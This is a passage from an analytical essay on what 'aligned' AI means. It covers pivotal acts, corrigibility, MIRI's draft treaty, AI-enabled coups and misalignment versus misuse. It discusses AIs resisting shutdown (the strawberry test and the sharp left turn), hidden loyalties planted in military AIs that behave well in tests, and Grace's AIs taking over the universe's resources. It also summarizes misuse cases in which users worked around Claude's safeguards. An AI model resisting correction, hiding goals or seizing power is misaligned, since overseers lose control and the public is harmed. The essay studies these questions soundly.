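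The chip factories would still be standing, so melting the chips once would gain only the time it takes to replace them. It would be pivotal if the AI's controllers could repeat it or had a plan for the time they gained.

The controllers could not rehearse the operation. Developers can let an AI fail at a video game a million times, but people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all the GPUs. The controllers also could not fully check the plan. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that if people can completely understand an AI's plans in advance, the AI is weaker than they are in that field and can't do anything they couldn't already do themselves. He compares an AI carrying out a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. He also tests other people's alignment proposals by asking how they would align a system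 that could shut down every GPU in the world. Many fail because the system they describe could not do this, or could do it but would not be easy to align.

He therefore concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that would prevent catastrophe and are impossible without AI, but that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. The argument works well against ideas such as having a chatbot improve public debate, which would leave every other developer free to continue. It is less convincing where people could already act if they agreed to, as with a ban on making the chips, which would not need AI.

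The order of events that Snider considers lucky also raises a difficulty for the argument. An AI that is far better than people at research but acts poorly in the world might solve alignment for its developers, much as Arbital's fifty researchers would. But those researchers were pivotal because no one else had researchers like them. If every large developer has such an AI, the careless ones speed up too.

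### Two strawberries

The example of destroying GPUs shows how much power a pivotal AI needs. Yudkowsky uses another task, which would save nobody, to show how much control its makers need. The AI must place on a plate two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares explains what each part of the task tests. Copying a strawberry cell by cell requires a very capable AI. If the AI does this instead of something else, its makers have shown that they can direct it at a goal they chose. If it then does nothing, it is probably corrigible, meaning it accepts limits and lets people correct it or switch it off. It might instead have an extremely good grasp of what people mean by doing nothing.

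"Do nothing else" is a hard instruction to satisfy, because an AI that cares only about the strawberries has a reason to guard the plate, keep checking its work, and resist anyone who might switch it off too early. Yudkowsky reports in *AGI Ruin* that MIRI looked for a consistent formal description of an AI that lets people switch it off but doesn't try to make them do so, and never found one.

Soares doubts that good behaviour in training would show that developers had solved this. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that uses video games to train an AI to let certain characters remove it from the game, and not to strip the landscape for minerals. The training seems to work, but then the AI becomes able to master fields it never trained on, such as bioengineering, well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. By now it has strong reasons to stay running, and it stops behaving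 as it learned to in the games. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". Snider writes that it hasn't happened, even though AI can now do superhuman research. That is encouraging, but proving a theorem gives an AI little reason to resist its developers, so this only weakly tests Soares's prediction.

Some researchers doubt that the strawberry task is a good test of alignment. One pointed out that about 1.8 people die every second, so an AI that cared about human life would be unlikely to put the strawberries on a plate and then do nothing. Such an AI might fail the test and still be safe to run, in which case the task could be harder than anything humanity needs to solve. Another critic found "nothing else" unclear, since the AI has to get atoms from somewhere and would probably have to invent new technology. Corrigibility would resolve the first objection only if the AI put its instructions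 before its concern for the dying. An AI that passes the strawberry test may therefore be very different from one that shares human values.

### From shared values to a single task

In Yudkowsky's original plan, the AI would act on humanity's considered wishes, which he called its "coherent extrapolated volition". Bostrom calls an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own authority a Sovereign. If a Sovereign wanted exactly what humanity would want on reflection, it could safely ignore anyone who tried to stop it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky thinks building such an AI on the first attempt is far out of reach, because human values are too complicated to teach without practice and a failure would leave nobody to try again. He considers a corrigible AI without those values less hopeless, but still unworkable with known methods.

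Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a task AI might be easier to build. The AI can ask its users questions before and during a job, its makers can limit its power to what the job requires, and the job ends after a limited amount of effort. Properly describing one task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, is difficult but might still be simpler than describing everything people value. Arbital calls this a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The drawback is that a task AI remains a temptation to its users for as long as they can give it orders, whereas a Sovereign tempts its makers mainly while they are building it.

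Soares recommends that the first such AI pursue simple, limited goals that end the immediate danger. People could then hand the future to a process that can reliably work out what humanity values. He thinks aiming an AI at anything at all is harder than deciding where to aim it.

The "good idea" slogan and the entry on task AI appeared on the same site, so the dates are a problem for the forum reader who explained the slogan by this change of plan. Another researcher believes that a Sovereign was the plan in about 2004, give or take three years, but remembers thinking mainly about tasks on entering the field and treating the Sovereign as a useful thought experiment. This researcher did not know when Yudkowsky changed his mind. If he did so before 2015, he may have been thinking of task AI when he wrote the slogan.

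A Sovereign is aligned if it has the right values, but an AI that melts chips may have no values concerning justice or friendship. Its makers want it to complete one very large task without causing a disaster, and the slogan summarizes that goal.

Christiano doubted that a task AI would be easier to build. In the comments on Arbital's entry, he proposed a thought experiment in which a task AI that behaves safely by consulting people replaces most of those consultations with its own predictions of what they would say. He argued that the new version would fail catastrophically only if the original would have, or if it predicted wrongly. He expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, since an AI needs little understanding of people to predict that they won't give an order that would kill them.

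Yudkowsky answered that getting a cautious AI to make a burrito is probably much easier than getting it to predict whether people would approve of all the consequences of AI making burritos. He also feared that an AI looking for proposals people would approve might find a fatal one that they would approve by mistake.

This disagreement affects what "aligned" can mean. Christiano's AI stays safe by understanding what its controller wants. Yudkowsky was also interested in a "behaviourist" task AI, which understands materials well enough to build nanotechnology but avoids modelling human minds in any detail. Such an AI carries out orders, but it can hardly try to do whatever its controller wants when it knows so little about what that is. Running it might be a good idea even though it isn't intent-aligned in Christiano's sense.

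### How safe is safe enough

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares is willing to call such an AI "safe". Yudkowsky set this low standard in answer to readers who thought he demanded provable safety or perfect agreement with human values. Neither man thinks a 49% risk is good. Yudkowsky thinks that nearly all the difficulty lies in making it less than certain that the AI will kill everyone, and that developers who managed this could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

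The same passage gives mixed evidence on whether he judges an AI ex ante or by results. He writes that he looks only at "prospective results" and wants "justifiable cause to believe" that the AI will not kill everyone, which is an ex ante standard. But just before this he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Taken literally, that would count a developer as having solved alignment even if their AI had a 99% chance of killing everyone and they got lucky.

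Bensinger's 2018 standard was stricter about harm. He asked that people be able to use AI for some ambitious things without inadvertently causing anything the operator would consider terrible. But he didn't ask that AI be able to safely do everything its operator might want.

Both men want the AI to accomplish something, so a harmless AI can fail their standards by being useless. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is very safe but would not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* drops this requirement and defines an AI as aligned if it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe, so a sponge would count as aligned.

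The slogan has a similar gap. Turning on Google Maps is a good idea, but nobody thinks Google solved the alignment problem by doing so. Yudkowsky's fuller definition avoids this problem because it covers only "sufficiently advanced" machines, a phrase he left undefined. Arbital suggests that an advanced agent is one able to cause an astronomically significant event, good or bad. Google Maps is not advanced in this sense, so the definition does not apply to it.

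A very powerful AI that refuses every request is harder to classify. It is not intent-aligned, because it isn't trying to do what its controller wants. Turning it on does no harm, but it also does nothing to protect people. Under the broad definition, it is aligned if "a good idea" means no worse than leaving the AI off, but not if it means good enough to end the danger.

### Which definitions the chip-melting AI meets

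If the AI understands that its controllers want the GPUs destroyed and nobody harmed, and acts for that reason, it is intent-aligned with them. It would be just as intent-aligned if other developers posed no danger and destroying the GPUs were a terrible mistake, but running the AI would then lead to a bad outcome.

Conversely, running an unaligned AI could be a good idea. An AI might simply like melting GPUs, as one of the imaginary shoppers loved oranges, and lose interest in everything once there were none left. Christiano would not call it aligned, because it would ignore its controllers if they changed their minds. Yudkowsky would presumably accept it, since he writes in *AGI Ruin* that he no longer cares how the AI works.

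Suppose a well-meaning but clumsy AI mistakes the chips in medical equipment for GPUs, and a million patients die. On Christiano's definition, the AI is aligned but not competent enough. It passes Yudkowsky's test because the deaths are far below his limit of a billion, but it fails Bensinger's because it has inadvertently done something terrible by its controllers' own standards.

Yudkowsky's threshold makes sense only given what he expects to happen without a pivotal act. The worst AI it allows has a 49% chance of killing all 8 billion people and a 51% chance of killing one billion. The expected number of deaths is 0.49 × 8 + 0.51 × 1, or about 4.4 billion. If everyone will die without a pivotal act, running this AI saves about 3.6 billion lives in expectation. Counting only people alive today, and assuming that the act removes the danger completely, the AI is worth running if the chance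 of extinction without it is above 4.4 ÷ 8, or 55%. Someone who puts that chance at 20% expects 1.6 billion deaths without the AI, and so should not run it.

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the AI but disagree about whether it is outcome-aligned, because they expect other developers to do different things. Whether it is outcome-aligned can also change while the AI stays the same, as it did when the railway put up a fence beside the school. If governments agreed to stop GPU production, and this cut the chance of extinction from 90% to 20%, turning on the AI would go from a good idea to a very bad one.

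## Ending the danger by agreement, and the case against pivotal acts

Governments could try to stop dangerous AI without using an AI to do it. In November 2025, the governance team at MIRI, where the idea of a pivotal act arose, published a detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Like the AI that melts chips, the treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence before people know how to do it safely.

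The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council. The coalition would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so training a new model with that many operations would be illegal. People could keep using the models they already had.

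To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would find the chips, and inspectors would monitor how they were used. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty would also ban some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without asking permission. The coalition would look for banned research by interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers, which may be feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people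 have the skills. If a country carried on regardless, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead in AI, and that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They think the present course is more dangerous, even when it comes to abuse of power, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

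They believed the plan would work if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that it could soon be out of date. Once somebody has an AI that can do much of AI research itself, limits on training are no longer enough, because people would also have to control how that AI is used. By late 2026, Yudkowsky and Snider expected AI research to speed up soon. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict the use of some existing models as well as the training of new ones.

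Cheating is another problem. Manheim (2026) points out in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* that any treaty looks unstable because the first country to secretly build a superintelligence could gain so much. He suggests that countries publicly agree to punish a cheat by more than the cheat gained. A future superintelligence would then know what people wanted done about the violation that created it. This might deter a government that expects its AI to care about such an agreement, but not one that expects its AI simply to obey.

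In 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no political will for a full halt and proposed building up to it in stages. There is more interest now. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In September, several world leaders called for restraint in speeches at the United Nations. Aguirre welcomed this in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) but wanted practical measures, and Miotti, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urged governments not to wait for another warning. None of this amounts to a treaty, and wanting AI to slow down is a much weaker position than accepting foreign inspectors in one's data centres.

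### Why MIRI turned to a treaty

Until 2023, MIRI had much more hope of stopping dangerous projects with an aligned AI than through an agreement between governments. It changed its mind for two reasons. First, it no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. Its own research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed by the end of 2020, and it did not think the rest of the field was doing much better. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives its researchers' view that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would cause an unprecedented catastrophe.

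The second reason was that, after the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI still considered a treaty very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reports that Bensinger, who had defended pivotal acts two years earlier, was now proposing that the United States lead an international alliance to halt progress.

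Neither reason is an objection to pivotal acts as such. MIRI had concluded only that nobody would be able to build the necessary AI in time. Others had argued since 2022 that even planning a pivotal act was a mistake.

### What planning a pivotal act does to a company

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company to build advanced AI should use it to shut down all the others by force. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he asked how adopting this plan would affect a company long before it had an AI that could carry it out.

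The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Such people find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, which would stop wanting to work with them. As the company grew, its staff would know each other less well and might suspect any new colleague with different opinions of being disloyal to the plan. If they obtained a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before rivals could stop them or prepare a defence, and in their hurry might cause the disaster they wanted to prevent.

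Rivals would also respond, because people change jobs and other companies would hear about the plan. They would fear for their property and even their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware might go wrong and hurt someone, so they would race harder and take more risks. A second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), adds that the company's own chief executive should be nervous. An employee who is willing to destroy other people's computers for the greater good might one day leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the boss.

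Critch also found a gap in the reasoning behind the plan. He agreed that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably cause it eventually. But it does not follow that the first company must stop them itself. On the way to advanced AI, the company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

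He thought humanity should have the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet. These could include devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He objected only to AI companies planning to build and use them.

In the second essay, Critch described how many institutions could bring about such a change together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse devices shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if some countries and companies designed the devices and others installed them under their own laws. Critch thought the process would be safer because it would change the world piece by piece. He also thought it would be easier because no single group would alarm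 others by trying to remake the world, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak and harmless AI could carry out a pivotal act, but he saw this as a reason for no single group to attempt one.

### Replies to Critch

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that a demonstration would move governments. In the comments under *Pivotal Act Intentions* on the Alignment Forum, he cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Everyone understands what a plague is, no large industry depends on this research, and scientists have demonstrated alarming results, but the world has not banned it. AI would be harder to ban on each of these counts. Yudkowsky more bluntly called Critch's proposal a "fairytale" about what people would not have to do in a brighter world.

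Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act without considering what led up to it. He argued that a company holding such a plan for years would frighten people, and that this fear is one of the plan's effects. Wentworth accepted this, but thought Critch had only listed the drawbacks of one strategy without comparing it with the other. He believed that a group aiming to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for how everyone else would react.

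He gave no calculation for this, and another commenter gave a good reason to doubt it. After the chips melt, every government will regard the company as an enemy. The company's AI will have to defeat their armies or persuade them to submit, and then prevent anyone from rebuilding the factories. An AI that can safely do all this sounds about as hard to build as one that shares human values, but a pivotal act was supposed to require only a more limited AI. Wentworth suggested AI-written propaganda, or tiny machines that keep destroying GPUs and do nothing else, though he considered neither idea realistic.

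About a year later, Wentworth conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to restricting AI, which was some evidence against his view. He still did not expect a ban on research.

Yudkowsky also complained that Critch's immune system sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch had left out the details. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. These were fair questions, and most of the answers are in the draft treaty that his own institute produced three years later. They are somewhat frightening. Two powerful governments would run the system, with inspectors at every large site, and countries that refused might have their projects disrupted. But the rules would be public and governments would enforce them, so a rival company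 would have less to fear from the treaty than from another company's secret plan.

Bensinger's main reply was that "safer" can mean two things. An action can be less likely to cause a disaster, or less likely to be followed by one. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, US regulators blocked many tests, which reduced the harm from bad tests but did much more harm by limiting testing. Similarly, an AI company that gives up on pivotal acts is less likely to destroy the world itself, but somebody else may destroy it. Bensinger expected this within a few years of the first advanced AI unless something stopped it. He also expected careful companies to be slower than careless ones, so he did not want to burden the careful ones with extra steps.

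He also worried that Critch would make the subject impossible to discuss. If a pivotal act then turned out to be necessary, people would attempt it in a panic, without decades of careful thought. He wanted people to consider both options, though he thought that if humanity survived, there was only a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process would be the reason. A researcher who disagreed with him gave roughly the same odds to planned pivotal acts.

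Bensinger's distinction is sound, but it also applies to his own side. A company that plans a pivotal act may never carry one out, and a disaster may still follow the race it helped speed up. Which effect is larger depends on how many companies would race anyway. One commenter thought companies already had so many reasons to race that one more would hardly matter.

### Reducing the danger gradually

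Christiano's criticism goes further than Critch's, because he doubts that humanity needs any single decisive change. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he lists three ways in which aligned AI systems can reduce the danger from unaligned ones. They can speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and use up the "free energy", meaning the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems have already fixed the insecure computers and taken the profitable investments, an unaligned AI that appears later will have fewer opportunities to exploit.

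Christiano also thought that a company strong enough to restrict the world's computers could impose any other rules it liked, so governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought they would respond more strongly and effectively than Yudkowsky expected. Getting governments to limit powerful computers would be an unusual political success, but Christiano still gave it better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity overall.

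Bensinger replied that having aligned AI systems as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones would not be enough, because attackers have the advantage and somebody would still have to prevent an attack. Christiano compared this to terrorism, where destroying things gradually becomes easier and states respond with better defences, laws and treaties. He thought a stronger world government might eventually be necessary, but only after AI systems had done what would take humans decades or centuries of thinking.

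The dispute is mainly about whether defences can keep up with dangerous new technologies. Scher and colleagues side with Bensinger, expecting at least one new technology, possibly a biological weapon, to be too dangerous and too hard to defend against. Christiano predicted that AI would make large contributions to research before it could overpower people, which fits what has happened so far. But that research ability also helps developers who are not working on alignment.

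Another researcher objected to the term "pivotal act" because it draws an artificial line between acts that save the world and acts that merely help. The researcher drew a comparison with a nuclear power station. A heroic team of firefighters may occasionally save one, but most of its safety comes from many layers of ordinary precautions, each stopping some faults from spreading. The researcher argued that people who look for pivotal acts will think up heroic stories and neglect ordinary precautions.

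Bensinger thought this was too general to be useful, because even if heroic acts rarely matter in complicated situations, AI might be the exception, and a rule of thumb gives no way to tell when it has failed. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests speaking of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI as a compromise. This keeps the requirement that aligned AI be strong enough to protect people, but leaves open whether it does so in one step or many.

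The draft treaty partly supports each side. Its stages build on one another, as the comparison with the power station would suggest. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Most of the benefit comes only when nearly everyone has joined, so a half-finished treaty may be worth much less than half of a complete one.

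### How much time a halt would buy

Pivotal acts and treaties are both supposed to give people time to solve alignment properly. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024), Cederborg argues that the people in charge may not get to use that time.

Cederborg imagines a group of humans who have enhanced their own intelligence over several generations. They build a limited AI that runs them as software, gives them unlimited time to think, and removes any danger posed by rival projects. If a majority votes for it, they can launch a Sovereign, an AI that acts on its own authority. Then the newest and cleverest generation discovers that the last round of enhancement has changed its values. Because the others may take away its vote if they find out, this generation has a reason to persuade them to launch an existing design immediately, before anyone has checked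 it thoroughly.

Such a design can have a hidden flaw. One published version of Yudkowsky's original plan, coherent extrapolated volition, lets representatives of every person negotiate over what the AI should do. Cederborg points out that it gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and that nobody noticed this for years. People who are good at building an AI to a given design may be bad at spotting its flaws.

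Wentworth objected that something that doesn't buy ample time is by definition not a pivotal act. Another reader pointed to Arbital's example of fifty researchers running at high speed, which counts as a pivotal act even though the researchers might still fail. Cederborg still removed the term from the title, because the original title implied that launching the limited AI was good, and he had not meant to take a position on that.

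His story depends on many unlikely details, and he offers it only as one example of a general problem. In his second example, which is closer to real politics, voters control the limited AI, and launching a Sovereign requires a two-thirds majority. A group that has this majority but is slowly losing it may launch its favourite design while it still can.

The same thing could happen under a treaty. A government that expects to lose influence on the executive council, or suspects another member of cheating, has a reason to leave early and build a superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement. A halt therefore provides less time than its official length, unless the members trust one another enough to wait.

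### Whether a treaty is a kind of alignment

Suppose a company builds an AI that does exactly what its makers want, and they tell it to shut down every rival. A foreign government notices, panics, and hands control of its weapons to an untested AI. The company's AI was intent-aligned throughout, but turning it on was a bad idea because of how the frightened government reacted, so by the slogan it was not aligned.

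Most of the harms Critch describes do not affect whether the AI counts as aligned, because they happen before the company turns it on. By the time the company has its AI, the staff are already suspicious and the rivals are already racing. Turning it on might then be the best remaining choice, and the AI would count as outcome-aligned, even though the plan that produced it made the world more dangerous. Critch's argument is about which plans a company should adopt, and neither definition of alignment was meant for evaluating those plans.

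Conversely, a treaty can make it reasonable to run an AI that would otherwise be too dangerous. Suppose a small company has an obedient AI that writes excellent software. Running it is a bad idea if thieves could copy it and use thousands of chips to train it into something dangerous. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would notice anyone gathering that many chips, so running the AI might become a good idea. Like the fence beside the school, the treaty makes the machine safer to use without altering it.

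If alignment is the study of how to make running AI a good idea, then chip inspections, export controls and diplomacy all seem to be alignment research. Christiano made the same objection about physics, but it is harder to dismiss here because Arbital already lists arms races between AI developers as an alignment topic.

Defenders of the broad definition have a few ways to limit it. The forum reader who quoted the slogan applied it only to the decision to turn on an AI, which would leave out a GPU ban. Bensinger describes the subject as the full *technical* problem of making powerful AI safe and aimable, which excludes treaties. Dai's limit helps less because it includes problems that AI makes much worse, and an arms race over AI is one of those. He would also need to insist that better AI design is the best way to solve it.

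Bensinger's limit on what the field studies works well for deciding who should do what. An alignment researcher takes the world's laws and rivalries as given and looks for a machine that would be good to run in that world, while a diplomat tries to change the laws. But whether a machine counts as aligned still depends on the world it runs in, so a diplomat who succeeds can change which machines count as aligned.

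MIRI's governance team use "aligned" more narrowly in the treaty itself. Scher and colleagues write that an "aligned superintelligence" might give whoever built it unrivalled economic and military power. They list concentrated power and human misuse among the problems that would remain even if people solved alignment quickly, and they want the halt to last long enough to deal with those too.

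## An obedient AI used to seize power, and the line between misalignment and misuse

Scher and colleagues want time to deal with concentrated power because an AI that obeys its owner perfectly could make that owner extremely dangerous. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought.

A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to occupy the ministries and officials to keep collecting taxes, and any of them may refuse, stall or warn somebody. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how this restrains governments, even totalitarian ones, which also have to staff their security forces with people. Soldiers and police may overthrow a government that antagonises them or badly harms the communities they come from, or they may stand aside while others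 overthrow it.

AIs could take these people's place. Once AIs can do the work of soldiers, officials and planners, a leader could replace the staff of an army or a government with AIs that obey him even when his orders are illegal. Alternatively, somebody who builds the AIs could give them a hidden loyalty that the army buying them doesn't notice until it depends on them. Either plan is easier if only a few people have the most capable AIs, because nobody else has anything comparable to defend with.

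The AIs that openly obey the leader are aligned with him by Christiano's definition. He wants the parliament occupied and his opponents arrested, and the AIs understand this and would stop if he changed his mind. They are not outcome-aligned, because running them will probably end in dictatorship. From the leader's point of view, turning them on is an excellent idea, so they fail the slogan's standard only if "good" means good for people in general, which is presumably what Yudkowsky meant.

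The hidden loyalty is harder to classify because the army's AIs are misaligned with the army but aligned with whoever planted the loyalty. Like the AIs that alignment researchers fear most, they behave well in tests while serving some other end, but they do so in obedience to a person. An auditor can use many of the same methods to search for a hidden goal whether a person planted it or training produced it by accident, though a person may also have deliberately disguised it.

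### Misuse that has already happened

People already use obedient AIs for smaller crimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means using Claude's answers without permission to train another model. The users included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, sellers of commercial spyware and state propaganda institutions. Some built systems to identify and monitor dissidents. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

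Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common misuse is. In most of the hacking operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. Claude also attacked real organisations during Anthropic's own security tests, but nobody wanted outsiders harmed in those tests, whereas the users in these cases intended the harm.

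According to Anthropic, individuals attacked many victims in hacking campaigns that would have needed a team of skilled operators a year earlier. A hacker who can use AI instead of colleagues doesn't need their consent, just as a coup leader with obedient AI wouldn't need the consent of soldiers. The comparison is imperfect because people who join a hacking gang have already agreed to the crime, while most soldiers have not agreed to a coup.

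Whether Claude was aligned in these cases depends on whose wishes count. It did what the spies asked, at least much of the time. Anthropic didn't want it to help them and had safeguards to prevent this, which such users keep trying to get around. Anthropic disrupted the operations it found, strengthened its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

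### Why many people keep the two problems apart

A misaligned AI has the wrong aim because something went wrong in its training, usually without anyone intending it. In misuse, a person supplies the wrong aim and the AI adopts it. The two problems need different remedies, carried out by different people. Training Claude to understand its users' wishes better would only have made it more useful to the spies, and arresting the spies would not fix a model that interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. Researchers can look for flaws in training, but stopping a coup is mainly a job for legislators, courts, officers and voters.

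Using one word for both problems hides these differences and the possibility that solving one problem makes the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that progress on alignment can increase the risk of misuse. Under the broad definition, this claim would be a contradiction, because it would mean that making AI safer to run can make it more dangerous to run. They can state the problem without contradiction because they use the narrow definition.

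Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also have a more political reason to be wary of the broad sense of alignment. Leading AI companies often describe alignment as serving human goals in general, but their techniques can make a model serve whoever uses them. They worry that the broad description lets companies take credit for more safety than the companies have provided.

### Bob's business

In *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), Katja Grace doubts that disasters divide neatly into misuse, misalignment and accidents. She starts by defining each category by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators did not. In an accident, the people in power did not want it, and it happened through error.

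In her example, Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he does and struggle otherwise. But AIs of this kind gradually collect resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that they will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as business owners buy petrol vehicles even when they believe climate change will be a catastrophe. In the end, the AIs put all the resources in the universe into a great many thriving 21st-century businesses.

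The AIs' own values prevailed, which suggests misalignment. But Bob knew what he was choosing and preferred it to a long and glorious human future in which his business did less well, so the case also looks like misuse. The AI's makers or the legislators may have left the decision to him by accident. Grace concludes that Bob and the AI chose the outcome together, and that this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

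Grace's example is a good objection to any scheme that gives each disaster a single cause. It is a weaker objection to the narrow definition, which classifies AIs rather than disasters. Suppose Bob retires and tells his AI to close the business and give the money away. An aligned AI would do so, but the AI in Grace's example would resist if it could, because it wants the business to keep succeeding. That AI is therefore misaligned with Bob, and the same disaster can also reflect Bob's carelessness about other people.

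If Bob were the only buyer, fixing either fault would prevent the disaster. An AI that did what Bob wanted would not take the universe for itself, and a more conscientious Bob would not buy the AI. With a million business owners, one conscientious Bob makes hardly any difference, because his competitors will still buy the AI. Either the maker has to fix the AI before selling it, or a law has to stop the sale. The two faults are worth distinguishing even where a disaster needs both, because they are not equally easy to correct.

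### Alignment with the operator and with everyone else

Bob's purchase has what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the deal. Korinek and Balwit (2022) use this idea in *Aligned with Whom?* to distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

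The argument begins with the principal–agent problem. Economists usually study an agent who already has aims, such as a worker who would rather not work hard. The employer can't easily change those aims, so it offers bonuses or threatens dismissal. Someone who builds an AI can shape its aims directly, but this can fail at any of several steps. The operator has to work out what the goals are and convey them to the AI, which then has to turn them into the right actions. The operator could reduce the risk by giving the AI less freedom, but an agent is only useful if it is free to apply abilities or knowledge that its principal lacks.

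Korinek and Balwit illustrate the distinction with two imaginary developers. Ted builds software to screen job applications and, to avoid racial bias, leaves race out of the data. The software learns to use names, addresses and schools instead, and its choices are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not want the bias. Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network so that users spend more time there. When he learns that the system is making politics much more polarised, he changes nothing. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does what Mark wants.

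Ted's case shows that direct alignment is slightly wider than Christiano's intent alignment. Ted's software, like MCAS, doesn't represent what anybody wants, so it is doubtful that it is trying to serve Ted or anybody else. Korinek and Balwit can still count it as a failure of direct alignment, because they include the step from goals to actions. The software also harms the applicants it unfairly rejects, so a system that fails at direct alignment can also harm others.

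Better direct alignment would not help with Mark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his system earns him 10 a day and its effects on politics cost everyone else 15. Society loses 5 a day, but Mark counts only his 10 and keeps it running. If engineers make it better at holding users' attention, it might earn him 12 and cost others 20, raising society's loss to 8. If a law instead makes Mark pay for the harm, the original system costs him 15 to earn 10, so he has a reason to change it. Korinek and Balwit therefore look to governance to solve social alignment, through laws, social norms, markets and the technical design of systems.

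A coup is an extreme externality because one person gains a country and everyone else loses their say in how it is run. The coup leader's AIs are directly aligned but socially misaligned. Social alignment is not quite the same as outcome alignment, because it concerns the goals an AI pursues rather than the results. An AI could pursue society's goals and still hit somebody it cannot see. Social alignment is closer to Christiano's definition, with society as the controller.

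Society is a difficult controller to align an AI with, because its members want different things. Economists handle this in theory with a social welfare function, a formula that combines everybody's welfare into a single ranking of outcomes. Korinek and Balwit treat such a ranking as an ideal that nobody can achieve in practice, and settle for a partial ranking that covers only some choices. Preventing a coup would be an easy case for a partial ranking. Mark's network would be harder, since many of his users presumably enjoy the posts that polarise them. A socially aligned AI would also sometimes have to refuse its operator's orders, and somebody would have to decide when it should.

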